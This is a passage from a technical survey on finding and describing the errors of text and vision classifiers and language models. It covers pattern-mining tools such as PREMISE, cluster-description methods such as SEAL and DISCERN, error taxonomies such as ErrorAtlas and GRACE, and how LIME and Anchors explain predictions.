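The rule list has fewer patterns than there are diseases. SPuManTE found its 4,000 patterns in only 50 tissue samples because the researchers had to cut down the dataset to get the program to run.

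### Tests with planted patterns

With real data, nobody knows all of a model's weaknesses, so nobody can tell how many a tool has missed. Researchers therefore generate artificial data, plant patterns in it, and check how many of them the tool finds.

Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) summarize a comparison of PREMISE with more than ten other approaches in *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*. Some, including Slice Finder, never finished a run. The seven that did performed poorly, often returning thousands of patterns when the researchers had planted only a few. PREMISE recovered the planted patterns even when the data was noisy and one label was much more common than the other, and it handled vocabularies of thousands of words.

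Later tests by Walter and colleagues were less favourable to PREMISE, although two of the three researchers had also worked on it. They planted patterns of 5 to 15 features and scored each method from 0 to 1, with partial credit for incomplete patterns. PREMISE scored about 0.5, better than the older tools but well below DiffNaps, a neural network in which each hidden unit stands for one pattern. PREMISE also failed to finish within 24 hours when there were more than 20,000 features.

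That limit seems to conflict with the study of names in text, where PREMISE handled 23,000 items in a few hours. The artificial data were much denser, which probably explains the difference. With 20,000 features, each row contained several hundred of them, while a sentence rarely contains more than a few dozen words. The planted patterns were also longer than most that PREMISE has found in text. So the score of 0.5 probably understates how well it finds short word patterns.

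When Walter and colleagues randomly deleted features from the planted patterns, PREMISE's score fell quickly, while DiffNaps was almost unaffected until they had deleted more than 20%. This result is more worrying for text, because people often leave out or replace a word when they rephrase a question, which has a similar effect. However, DiffNaps can only join features with "and", so it cannot express alternatives such as "color, colors or colour".

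### Questions about pictures

Hedderich and colleagues applied PREMISE to two models that answer questions about pictures. One was Visual7W, from 2016, and the other was LXMERT, from 2019. Both had been among the best of their time but still made many mistakes. These are some of the patterns that PREMISE linked to errors by Visual7W:

| Pattern | Example question |
|---|---|
| "how" and "many" | How many elephants are there? |
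| "what" and exactly one of "color", "colors", "colour" | What color is the bench? |
| "on", "top" and "of" | What is on the top of the cake? |
| "left" and "to" | What can be seen to the left? |
| "on", "wall" and "hanging" | What is hanging on the wall? |
| "how", "does" and "look" | How does the woman look? |
| "what", "does" and exactly one of "say", "like", "think", "know", "want" | What does the sign say? |

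PREMISE also picked out questions containing words outside the model's vocabulary, which the model receives only as a placeholder. A larger vocabulary is an obvious remedy for this weakness.

Several of the other patterns suggest that the model lacked certain abilities, such as counting, locating objects and reading signs. Other researchers had already identified the counting problem through manual analysis, which makes that interpretation more credible. The rest are still interpretations, since the model might do badly on "What does the sign say?" because it can't read, or because there are so many possible answers that it rarely gives the recorded one.

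LXMERT shared some of these weaknesses, but PREMISE found no pattern about colours in its errors. The researchers suggest that newer models may have improved at handling colours. LXMERT may also have kept a smaller weakness with colours, whose pattern did not save enough bits to enter the list.

Because PREMISE compares right answers with wrong ones, it also finds patterns that go with unusually good performance. One such pattern was "who" and "took" with exactly one of "photo", "picture", "pic", "photos" and "photograph". The recorded answer to these questions in this dataset is nearly always "photographer", so a model can get them right without using the picture, even though identifying who took a picture from the picture itself should be very difficult. PREMISE found the questions about clocks, where the model got credit for a placeholder, in the same way.

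These undeserved successes partly answer the objection that studying errors can't reveal shortcuts because shortcuts mostly produce right answers. But they are hard to detect when a model is usually right anyway. Suppose "Posting" occurred in 220 of 1,000 held-out posts given to the newsgroup classifier, which has 94% accuracy. Even if the classifier got all 220 right, sending the word separately would save only about 22 bits. Adding a one-word pattern takes about 26 bits with a vocabulary of 1,000, and more with a larger one, so PREMISE would probably not report the shortcut.

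### Names in unfamiliar text

Hedderich and colleagues studied a name-recognition model that did well on the kind of text its developers had used to train and test it, with an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines precision, the share of marked names that are correct, with recall, the share of real names that the model finds. On OntoNotes, a more varied collection, the score fell to 0.61.

PREMISE's 190 patterns pointed to several causes of the errors. The two collections had been prepared differently for the computer, their labellers had followed different rules about what counts as a name, and the Bible excerpts were unlabelled. The roughly 4,100 rules from Anchors may have contained the same clues, but finding them would have taken much more reading.

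The researchers then tested whether the patterns could help improve the model. They fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on a small number of new examples. Fine-tuning on sentences that contained the patterns raised its F1 score to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for sentences chosen at random.

This shows that sentences chosen by pattern were better training examples than sentences chosen at random, but it doesn't show that the patterns themselves were responsible. Sentences chosen by pattern are more likely to be ones the model gets wrong, and a model usually learns more from its mistakes than from examples it already gets right. The researchers didn't include a third group, made up of misclassified sentences chosen without regard to patterns. If that group had also produced a score of 0.67, a list of errors would have been just as useful for retraining.

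Patterns would still have a practical advantage over a list of errors, because people can search for them in unlabelled text, while finding misclassified sentences requires labels. A company could use the patterns to decide which new sentences to pay someone to label.

Part of the improvement may also come from the model adapting to the new collection's labelling rules, which is useful if people want those rules. But if the fine-tuning sentences included the unlabelled Bible excerpts, the model could have raised its score by learning to ignore biblical names.

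A longer list of patterns is better for some purposes. *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models* (2023) describes a method that adjusts a model's output for groups on which the model is inaccurate. The paper doesn't use PREMISE because PREMISE summarises the errors in a few patterns and could leave out useful conditions. A long list is usually too much for a person looking for causes, but a program can use it to apply corrections automatically.

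### Comparing two sets of generated texts

The method can also compare groups other than right and wrong answers. Spotlight, which Hedderich and colleagues used in 2025 to compare texts from two prompts, also works on texts from two language models. A program looks for word patterns that are more common in one group, and a person then reads the texts that contain them. Such comparisons are useful for stories and emails, which have no single correct answer.

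The same prompt produces different texts each time, so the method has to separate lasting differences from random variation. The researchers built three benchmarks and inserted the differences themselves, so they knew the true ones.

The first test used stories about doctors. In one group, half of the doctors were men, and in the other, the share of men ranged from 60% to 90%. With 100 stories per group, PREMISE found a difference in pronouns when the share was 70% or more, but missed it at 60%. At 80%, it missed the difference with 10 stories per group but found it with 50. A simple method that scores single words by how characteristic they are of each group found the difference in all these cases.

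The second benchmark used emails from students to professors. The researchers made half of them less formal through changes up to ten words long, such as replacing "Dear Professor" with "Hey". PREMISE achieved an F1 score of only 0.37, while the word-scoring method and two subgroup discovery tools, Cortana and PySubgroup, scored 0. The researchers left out SPuManTE and the language models they had tried on the first benchmark because these could not process enough text.

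The score of 0.37 is low partly because it counts only exact matches. For the phrase "I hope this email finds you well", PREMISE returned "hope", "email", "finds" and "well", which counts as a failure although a reader would recognise the phrase. When any overlap counts as a match, PREMISE had a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.7. That standard is very lenient, since "Dear" alone would count as finding "Dear Professor". Together, the two scores suggest that most of the patterns PREMISE reports are real but that they are often incomplete.

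In the third benchmark, the researchers took 10,000 positive film reviews and replaced the favourable adjectives in half of them with their opposites. All the tools except Cortana found the common adjectives. PREMISE missed many of the less common ones, as one would expect from a method that accepts a pattern only if it saves more bits than are needed to encode it. Only PySubgroup reliably found adjectives of medium frequency.

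The researchers used PREMISE for the rest of their work because it could find longer phrases and reported few false ones. In one test, they asked a language model whether it agreed with various opinions and changed only the separator between parts of the prompt. About half of the answers disagreed with the stated opinion when the separator was a line break, and 92% disagreed when it was a double bar. The researchers also compared an OpenAI model with the newer one that replaced it. More than 60% of the newer model's stories about a doctor's day mentioned oatmeal for breakfast, which few people would have thought to check for.

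Another experiment tested whether patterns help people notice differences. Fifty people recruited online read two groups of ten short texts and described how the groups differed. In one task, the groups differed in a doctor's gender. In the other, they differed in the crops on a farm, with corn in one group and beans and maize in the other.

Without a pattern, fewer than 60% noticed the difference in gender and only 25% noticed the difference in crops. In the farming task, 54% reported other differences, although the crops were the only systematic one. Success rates rose when people saw a pattern, especially in the farming task. However, every pattern shown pointed to the real difference. The study therefore shows that people can use a correct pattern, but not how they would handle a list that also contained incomplete or misleading ones.

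### What word patterns cannot express

Word patterns ignore word order. A pattern that requires "left" and "to" matches both "What can be seen to the left?" and "What is left to eat?" If a model fails only on the first kind of question, the second kind lowers the pattern's error rate and makes the pattern harder to find. No pattern of this kind can capture a model's tendency to confuse who chased whom.

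Compression methods can account for order. *Seqret* (2025) uses the minimum description length principle to find rules in sequences of events, where one series of events tends to follow another. Its encoding records whether the expected events occur, how long they take to begin, and the gaps between them. A similar method for errors could distinguish "to the left" from "left to", but it would have to search even more possible patterns than a method that ignores order.

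Patterns also can't express a general meaning. A model might fail on sarcastic reviews or on questions that require knowledge of history, but the texts in either group may have no words in common. Embeddings help with close alternatives such as "photo" and "picture", but not with a topic that people can discuss in hundreds of ways. PREMISE might then return several narrow patterns without showing what connects them, or nothing if each word is too rare. The Spotlight paper notes that its benchmarks do not cover differences in high-level topic, word order or how much information a text contains.

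The two ways of joining words also make it hard to specify that a word is absent, as in "questions with *how* but without *many*". The pattern "exactly one of *how* and *many*" would also include questions with *many* but without *how*.

Word patterns also leave out context outside the text. In the picture studies, they describe the questions but not the photographs. If a model fails because a photograph is dark or the object is half hidden, the cause doesn't appear in a question like "What color is the bench?" A researcher could add columns for brightness or the number of objects, but would first have to suspect that they matter.

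## Describing errors in sentences

A sentence can describe a group of texts that have no words in common, such as "reviews of places that turned out better than the customer expected". To write such descriptions, researchers group inputs with similar meanings, select the groups that the classifier often gets wrong, and state what the inputs in each group have in common.

### Grouping inputs by meaning and by error

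The grouping relies on embeddings, which can represent whole texts or images as well as single words. But a group of inputs with similar embeddings may include some that the classifier gets right and others that it gets wrong. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022 mainly for images, therefore groups inputs by their embeddings, true labels and the classifier's predictions together.

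According to *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023), Domino assumes that the data come from a fixed number of hidden groups. The embeddings in each group follow a bell curve around a centre, and each group has its own probabilities for every true label and every prediction. One group might contain snowy street scenes that include a stop sign but that the model usually labels "no stop sign". Domino starts with a rough guess at the groups, calculates how well each input fits each group, adjusts the groups to match, and repeats these last two steps.

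Hua and colleagues' own method, Edisa, replaces the true label with the distance between the label and the classifier's probabilities. For a positive review, the distance is 0.9 if the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 10%, and 0.55 if it gives 45%. This separates confident mistakes from near misses. To describe a group, they test which of 38 features, such as negation or the passive voice, are unusually common in it, so the description can only include features on that list.

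A language model can write descriptions without such a list. Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *SEAL*, took an early step in this direction. Their tool clusters the texts with the highest loss, roughly the worst 2%, and asks GPT-3 for a short label for each cluster. Clusters of more than 25 texts tended to get generic labels such as "restaurant reviews", so the tool splits them further. The researchers then measured the classifier's accuracy on all the texts that fit each label:

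| Label | Texts | Accuracy on these texts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club reviews | 574 | 90% | 95% |
| Waterfront business reviews | 11 | 72% | 95% |
| *Eragon* book reviews | 28 | 67% | 89% |
| Movies with "stranger" in the title | 121 | 76% | 86% |

The waterfront group has the largest gap in the table, but it contains only three errors in 11 reviews. At the overall error rate, 11 reviews would include three or more errors about 1.5% of the time, and the tool searched many groups before it found this one, so chance is a plausible explanation. The club reviews include about 57 errors instead of the expected 29, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

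Most of SEAL's labels are topics, probably because embeddings largely reflect what a text is about. A label like "frozen custard reviews" is easy to check, but it doesn't explain why a classifier would misjudge the sentiment of those reviews. In the paper's case study, a person browsing the clusters finds a more useful pattern: the classifier does badly on reviews by customers who expected little and were pleasantly surprised. The labels also revealed faulty data. Some groups had names like "terrible food" although the recorded sentiment was positive, and in many of these cases the classifier had correctly predicted negative sentiment.

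### How DISCERN refines a description

GPT-3 received only the texts in the cluster, so its label could also fit many texts outside it. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) added a step that tests each description on texts outside the cluster.

DISCERN first separates labelled texts by true class, then clusters the texts within each class. It starts with each text in its own cluster and merges the closest clusters until the remaining ones are too far apart. This usually gives clusters of 10 to 60 texts. DISCERN keeps the clusters on which the classifier's error rate is higher than its overall rate. SEAL takes its embeddings from the classifier's last layer, but DISCERN uses a separate embedding model, so the classifier can remain a black box.

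Next, GPT-3.5 reads up to 64 texts from a cluster. It notes their sentence type, topic and other shared attributes, then writes a one-line description.

A second language model, Mixtral, then labels texts from inside and outside the cluster "yes" or "no" for whether the description fits them. The description passes if it fits more than 80% of the texts inside and less than 20% of those outside. If it fails, GPT-3.5 receives the outside texts that the description wrongly included and writes a new one, for up to five rounds. For one cluster of news articles, the refined description added that the articles involved a debate.

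Finally, GPT-3.5 writes up to 100 new texts that fit the description, and Menon and Srivastava retrain the classifier with these added to its training data.

The 80% and 20% limits measure how well a description matches the cluster, not how well it predicts errors. Suppose a class has 440 texts. A cluster of 40 has an error rate of 60%, and the other 400 have an error rate of 20%. A description close to both limits fits about 32 texts in the cluster and 80 outside it. If the errors are evenly spread within each part, the classifier gets about 35 of these 112 texts wrong, or 31%. The error rate for the whole class is 24%, so the gap falls from 36 points for the cluster to 8 for the texts that fit its description.

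Menon and Srivastava tested whether the descriptions help find errors in new data. The classifier was wrong more often on the unlabelled texts closest to a description than on randomly chosen texts, but less often than on the texts where it was least confident. Someone who only wants to find likely errors is therefore better off using the classifier's confidence, if they can see it.

The descriptions also name the true class, as the instructions to GPT-3.5 require, so a user who doesn't know the right answer can't use the descriptions as warnings.

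### Whether descriptions make better training data

Menon and Srivastava tested DISCERN on questions sorted by type (TREC), news articles sorted by category (AG News), and tweets about COVID sorted by sentiment. For comparison, they also had GPT-3.5 write new texts by imitating the texts in the cluster, without any description. These are the accuracies of a small classifier, DistilBERT, after adding 1,000 new texts, with the standard deviation over five runs:

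| Dataset | Before | Examples alone | First description | Refined description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 58.5% | 78.0% ± 1.7 | 79.0% ± 1.9 | 79.2% ± 1.5 |
| AG News | 75.8% | 80.7% ± 1.1 | 81.0% ± 2.0 | 83.4% ± 1.0 |
| COVID tweets | 47.7% | 48.1% ± 1.1 | 48.6% ± 1.4 | 49.1% ± 0.8 |

Refined descriptions clearly beat examples alone on AG News. On the other two datasets, the difference was about one point, which is within the spread between runs. With 500 new texts instead of 1,000, the difference was less than half a point on all three.

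On TREC, nearly all the improvement came from adding texts that resembled the difficult clusters, with or without a description. Hedderich and colleagues did not make this kind of comparison when they used word patterns to choose training sentences. The TREC result suggests that much of the benefit in such experiments comes from finding the errors rather than describing them. How DISCERN formed the clusters also mattered far more than how it described them. With an older embedding model, accuracy on TREC reached only 68.2% instead of 79.2%.

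The refinement step may have compensated for a weak model writing the descriptions. When GPT-4 wrote them, the first version did better than the refined one on TREC (81.1% against 79.6%) and almost as well on AG News (86.4% against 86.9%).

All of these accuracies were measured on the texts that DISCERN clustered, and GPT-3.5 was given some of those texts when it wrote the training examples, so the improvements over the original classifier are probably overstated. The comparison between columns is fairer, since every method had this advantage. Adding new texts can also lower accuracy. With RoBERTa, a larger classifier, adding 1,000 texts to the COVID data reduced accuracy from 55.1% to between 46% and 48%, whichever method produced them.

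### Who decides whether a text fits

A computer can check whether a question contains "how" and "many" and get the same result every time. If a condition is described in a sentence, a person or model has to judge whether each text meets it, and judges can disagree.

Two judges might disagree about whether the condition "the place turned out better than the customer expected" fits this invented review: "I'd put off coming here for years. The soup was good and the waiter remembered my name." One might say it fits, because someone who puts off a visit for years presumably expects little, while the other might say it doesn't, because the customer never mentions any expectations.

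Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 reviews wrong. Forty reviews clearly meet the condition, and it gets 12 of those wrong. Another 60 are unclear, like the one above, and it gets 3 of those wrong.

| Judge | Reviews that fit | Errors among them | Error rate | Performance gap | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 12 | 30% | 25 points | 24% |
| Lenient | 100 | 15 | 15% | 10 points | 30% |

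The same sentence describes a serious weakness under one judge and a moderate one under the other, so a gap measured with one judge can mislead a reader who applies the sentence differently. DISCERN instructs Mixtral to answer "no" when unsure, which makes Mixtral a strict judge. A reader who doesn't know this may well apply the description more loosely.

A judge can also share the classifier's weaknesses. If a classifier fails on subtle sarcasm and the judge recognises only obvious sarcasm, then "the review is sarcastic" will appear to have a small gap, because the judge leaves out the texts that the classifier gets wrong. Menon and Srivastava chose Mixtral because it agreed with GPT-4 more than other open models did, so sharing GPT-4's mistakes would have counted in a model's favour. UNMASK, another method, writes its conditions in a form that a computer can execute.

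Free-form sentences also rule out the Bonferroni correction, because nobody can count the sentences a language model might have written. The remaining option is to test each description on held-out texts.

Menon and Srivastava also tested whether people can apply the descriptions. They recruited 24 workers online and showed them either a description of an error-prone cluster or examples from it. Each worker then saw six new texts and judged whether they belonged to that cluster. The texts from outside the cluster each closely resembled a text inside it, which made the task harder.

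Workers who saw a description were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw examples. If the workers were evenly divided, that would be 57 of 72 judgements against 45 of 72. Those who saw descriptions took about as long (177 seconds against 185) and rated them as more helpful, though the difference in ratings was only marginally significant. The study used one or two clusters from each dataset, so a few unusually good descriptions could account for much of the result.

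The workers judged whether texts belonged to a cluster, not whether the classifier would get them wrong. A worker could score perfectly without being able to tell which texts in the cluster were misclassified. Johnson and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can predict errors. They studied people using Domino and a similar tool, PlaneSpot, and tested those people's descriptions on new images.

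### Finding weak spots in language models

When a language model continues a story, many next words are acceptable, so it is often unclear what counts as an error. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing two models on existing text. It looks for contexts where one model gave the actual next word a higher probability than the other did.

The researchers used about 80 million words from websites, books, code and other sources. For each word, they combined an embedding that reflects its context with the probabilities from the two models into one list of numbers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns to rebuild each list from a small number of features. It had 3,000 features and used about 50 per word. Each feature defined a group of words, so a word could belong to many groups. For each feature, they collected up to 50 words for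 which it was strongest and discarded the feature if the two models hardly differed on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the remaining groups, and the researchers corrected or threw out bad descriptions.

Some of the groups are very specific, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were". In the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families, the larger models were better than the smaller ones at predicting dialect and non-standard spellings. The chat version of the smaller Llama 2 was worse than the base model at predicting text overall, with a perplexity of 13.9 against 9.9 (lower is better), but it did better in 17 of the 26 groups that distinguished the two, including some common grammatical constructions.

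Tjuatja and Neubig then checked whether such differences also appear in the text the models generate. They predicted which of two models would produce each of eight strings more often, and six of the predictions were correct. For example, Llama 2 was better at predicting tabs, and it also produced more of them.

Each group shows at most the 50 strongest cases out of 80 million words, so readers can't tell from it how common the difference is. A comparison also can't show whether a model is good or bad at something, since the better of two models may still do poorly.

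In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) involve a person in the grouping instead. In their example, GPT-5 was asked whether London or Montreal is further north and wrongly answered "Montreal". They suggest that it may associate cold places with the north. A program could then propose a similar case, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. GPT-5 wrongly answered "South", and a person would confirm that the two errors belong together. After each of the person's answers, the program updates its estimate of which errors belong in the group and chooses another case to ask about.

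They tested this on online comments, using embeddings from Llama 3.1 and groups that people had already defined. Asking about the comments whose membership the program was least sure of worked best. For comments that drew the reaction "disagree", the best version identified members with 85.8% accuracy after seeing labels for 250 comments, 2% of those available. With a simpler classifier, a few hundred labels were enough for groups such as comments about women or Christians, but accuracy on the "disagree" and "sad" groups improved little even with 1,000. Comments about the same identity tend to share words, whereas comments that people disagree with can be about anything.

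These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how common each group is. If 20% of comments belonged to a group, a program that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. Also, the result is a trained program that recognises members of the group, so someone would still have to describe what those members have in common.

### Where a model fails and what kind of mistake it makes

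Knowing which inputs a model fails on is different from knowing what kind of mistake it makes. Suppose a picture shows five ducks, and one model answers "How many ducks are in the picture?" with "two" while another answers "brown". Both errors fit the condition that the question contains "how" and "many", but the first model miscounted and the second seems to have misread the question. A model could also miscount when asked "Are there more ducks than roosters?", which doesn't meet the condition. A person can check whether a question meets the condition before the model answers, but can identify the kind of mistake only afterwards.

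Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, sort errors by the kind of mistake. Their method, ErrorMap, has a language model read the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer, and up to three correct answers from other models. The language model lists what a correct answer requires, finds the first major error and gives it a short label. It then groups these labels into categories, revises the categories as it reads more labels, and assigns each error to one category.

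ErrorAtlas uses this method to group about 7,000 errors, made by 83 models on 35 datasets, into 17 categories. The most common is "missing required element", with 15.6% of the errors, followed by "specification misinterpretation" with 11.5% and "logical reasoning error" with 9.1%. In one example of a missing element, GPT-4o was asked what the drug Tasmar contains. It named the active ingredient and explained what the drug is for, but left out the inactive ingredients, such as talc, that the reference answer listed. Whether the omission is a real failure depends on what the person wanted to know.

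On three difficult tests of reasoning and knowledge, the researchers judged that about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. This figure includes computation errors, which made up 22% of all errors, so it would be about half as large if calculation counted as reasoning.

Another language model checked the results and accepted 91% of the explanations of individual errors. It chose the assigned category over a random one 92% of the time, but this is an easy test because a random category is often obviously wrong. Neither figure measures how often people would agree.

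ErrorMap also needs answers that reveal something about how the model went wrong, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out many classification tasks. If a spam filter labels an email "not spam", the label contains no reasoning to examine. For a black-box classifier like this, a description of the inputs may be all that is available.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, distinguish four things that people often confuse when they discuss errors. The examples here apply their distinction to the ducks:

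| Level | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure events | Individual errors | Answering "two" when there are five ducks |
| Taxonomy categories | Labels that researchers give to similar errors | "Counting error" |
| Latent failure modes | Underlying patterns of failure that nobody observes directly | Treating overlapping animals as one |
| Interventions | Changes that prevent errors | Training on more crowded pictures |

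An error condition groups failure events by their inputs, while a taxonomy category groups them by the type of mistake. Both can offer clues to a latent failure mode, but neither is one. Taxonomy categories also don't correspond one-to-one with interventions. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that letting a model run Python code can prevent errors in arithmetic, unit conversion and counting, which are separate categories in ErrorAtlas.

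They also cite the 17 categories of ErrorAtlas as evidence that language models fail in a fairly small number of recurring ways. But ErrorMap's instructions set a maximum number of categories and tell the language model to aim for it. The number 17 therefore partly reflects that maximum, and a higher one might have produced more categories from the same errors.

### Whether another model finds the same categories

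If a language model devises the categories, they may reflect how that model tends to describe things. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) tested this in *GRACE* with errors in step-by-step reasoning. They gave ten models questions and the documents needed to answer them, then looked for steps that the documents did not support.

A language model called Qwen criticised the steps in its own words and flagged more than 30,000 as faulty. A program clustered these criticisms into 138 groups, which the researchers merged into eight categories. Four cover errors in using evidence, such as contradicting a document or attaching a fact to the wrong person. The other four cover errors in logic, such as reversing cause and effect or drawing too strong a conclusion. At first, nearly all the logical errors fell into a single cluster because Qwen usually described them in general terms. The researchers could separate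 them only after asking for the logical structure of each error.

They then had another model, Gemma, criticise the same steps, and assigned each criticism to the closest of the original clusters. The shares of the four evidence categories changed by three points or less. The logic categories were less stable:

| Category of logical error | Share with Qwen | Share with Gemma | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
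| Reversed reasoning | 25.7% | 13.3% | −12.4 |
| Overreaching claim | 23.8% | 28.4% | +4.6 |
| Wrong argument reading | 21.7% | 25.7% | +4.0 |
| Rule violation | 27.4% | 26.2% | −1.2 |

Pham and colleagues write that the ranking stayed the same, but in their figures reversed reasoning fell from second place to last and overreaching claims rose from third to first. This test also could not have revealed a new category, since every criticism had to go to an existing cluster.

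In a stricter test, they repeated the whole process with Gemma, without using the original clusters. People merged the new clusters into the same eight categories. This is better evidence that the categories are not specific to Qwen, but the merging depended partly on judgement. For example, the people merging put a cluster named "Direct Contextual Contradiction" under "wrong argument reading", even though "contradiction" was one of the evidence categories. People who had never seen the original eight categories might have grouped the clusters differently.

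Trained people can apply the categories fairly consistently. Pairs of annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 when choosing a category, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The categories' shares are less reliable because they vary with the judging model. If a developer used Qwen to analyse one system and Gemma to analyse another, the second system could appear to reverse its reasoning half as often even if both made the same mistakes.

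GRACE also shows that a search through wrong answers can miss many mistakes. Of the test cases with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. ErrorMap would not examine these cases, and a search for error conditions would count them as successes.

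## How LIME and Anchors explain one prediction about a text

LIME and Anchors both explain a classifier's answer to a single text. They make altered copies of the text, run the classifier on each, and use the results to work out which words the answer depends on.

The invented review "The soup was not bad and the bread was good" can serve as an example. Suppose a classifier calls it positive.

### How LIME gives each word a number

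LIME works with the distinct words in a text, and this review has eight. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the released program does:

1. It picks a random number from one to eight and deletes that many distinct words, also chosen at random. If it deletes "was", both occurrences go.
2. It asks the classifier how probable it is that the shortened copy is positive.
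3. It gives the copy a weight, which is higher the fewer words are missing.
4. After 5,000 copies, it fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's probability from the words present in each copy.

The weight of a copy in step 3 is

weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s))² / 2ν²)

Here s is the share of distinct words deleted, and ν is the bandwidth, which is 0.25 by default. A copy has a weight of 0.98 if a tenth of its words are deleted, 0.50 if half are, and 0.02 if nine tenths are.

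The linear model in step 4 has a starting value and one number per word:

estimated probability = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₈z₈

Each z is 1 if the copy contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The program chooses b and the w's to minimize the squared differences between its estimates and the classifier's probabilities, and copies with a higher weight count for more. It then shows the user the words with the largest w's. If "good" has a w of 0.6, its presence raises the estimated probability of the class by 60 percentage points. A word with a negative w lowers that probability.

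A linear model can match the classifier poorly even close to the original text. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the program can warn the user by measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it.

### How Anchors finds words that are enough

Anchors returns a set of words, called an anchor, that is enough to keep the prediction the same. It doesn't give each word a number, so it isn't strictly a feature attribution method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats it as a borderline case.

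To test a candidate anchor, the program makes copies of the text that keep the candidate's words. Each remaining word has a 50% chance of being replaced with a placeholder for an unknown word. The candidate's precision is the share of these copies that the classifier labels the same way as the original text. Its coverage is the share of copies that would contain all its words if they had the same chance of being replaced as the rest.

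An anchor's precision and coverage do not depend on whether the classifier is right, so the anchor for a wrong answer can have a precision of 97%. Unlike error coverage, an anchor's coverage can be computed without labels or a dataset.

Anchors looks for the anchor with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 95%. When a coin flip decides whether each word is kept, a two-word anchor has a coverage of one quarter and a three-word anchor one eighth, whichever words they contain. The highest coverage therefore means the fewest words, as Lopardo and Garreau (2022) note in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*.

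A review of 30 words has more than a billion possible anchors, so the program can't try them all. In the version Ribeiro and colleagues published, it begins with single words and estimates the precision of each from a few copies. It makes more copies for the candidates that are hard to tell apart, keeps the best ten, extends each by one word, and repeats. This search may miss the shortest anchor. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) cites a proof that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee an anchor even roughly as short as the shortest one.

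The released program uses the placeholder by default. The method as first published instead replaced words with similar words of the same part of speech, which gives more natural sentences. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, analysed the placeholder version because most users keep the default. They report that their results also hold when a language model fills in the replaced words.

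### Tests on classifiers with a known rule

Nobody knows the true reasons behind a large network's answer, so explanations of that answer are hard to check. Lopardo and Garreau therefore wrote simple classifiers and checked whether LIME and Anchors recovered the classifiers' rules. When the rule was that a review is positive if it contains "good", both methods picked out "good".

The second rule was "(not and bad) or good". The review about soup and bread satisfies both halves. On a review like this, Anchors reported only "good". That is correct by Anchors' standard, since "good" alone keeps the answer positive and is shorter than "not" with "bad". But a reader would not learn that the review would still be positive without "good".

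LIME gave a high weight to "good", equal and lower weights to "not" and "bad", and almost nothing to the other words. All the words in the rule appear, but the weights don't show how they combine. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas make it possible to compare this rule with a different one, "good and (not or bad)". These are the approximate weights for a long review that contains all three words:

| Rule | "good" | "not" | "bad" |
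|---|---|---|---|
| (not and bad) or good, default bandwidth | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| good and (not or bad), default bandwidth | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Either rule, if all copies count equally | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first rule classifies "The bread was good" as positive, and the second classifies it as negative. Someone who sees one row of weights cannot tell which rule produced it, and with a very large bandwidth the two rows become identical.

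In the third test, the classifier's rule required both "very" and "good". For "Food is very very very very good!", Anchors usually reported both words. With one more "very", it usually reported only "good", even though the classifier was the same.

The coin flips explain this. Anchors treats each occurrence of a word separately, so if it keeps only "good" in place, the answer stays positive as long as at least one "very" survives. The chance that all of them disappear halves with each extra "very":

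| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of "good" alone | Shortest anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | "very" and "good" |
| 2 | 75% | "very" and "good" |
| 4 | 93.8% | "very" and "good" |
| 5 | 96.9% | "good" |

A reader who took the last row as a general rule would wrongly expect "The food was good" to be positive. The 96.9% applies only to altered copies of one review that contains "very" five times. LIME avoids this problem because it deletes all occurrences of a word together.

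Lopardo and Garreau also tested logistic models, which add up a fixed score for each word. In one, "good" scored +5, "love" scored −1 and every other word scored zero. LIME reported "good" as evidence for the positive class and "love" as evidence against it. Anchors reported only "good", because keeping "love" in a review never makes a positive prediction more likely.

In these models the most important words are known exactly. The researchers measured how much each anchor overlapped with the same number of top-scoring words, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.67 for restaurant reviews and 0.22 for film reviews, and LIME did better. Anchors isn't designed to list the most important words, so a low score doesn't make its anchors false, but readers shouldn't treat an anchor as such a list.

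The later study by Lopardo and colleagues helps explain the low scores. In theory, Anchors should add words one at a time, starting with those that push hardest towards the prediction, until the anchor reaches the 95% threshold. In their test on film reviews, the overlap with this ideal was 0.32 for all positive predictions, but 0.59 for those where the model's probability was below 75%. When a model is very confident, many different short anchors pass and the program picks one more or less at random, so the chosen words are least informative for the model's most confident predictions.

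Uncertain predictions cause the opposite problem, because nearly any change can flip them. Ribeiro and colleagues show a census record that a model put in the higher income class with 57% probability. The anchor had to include nine of the record's twelve features, so it applies to few other people.

### How far LIME's weights can be trusted

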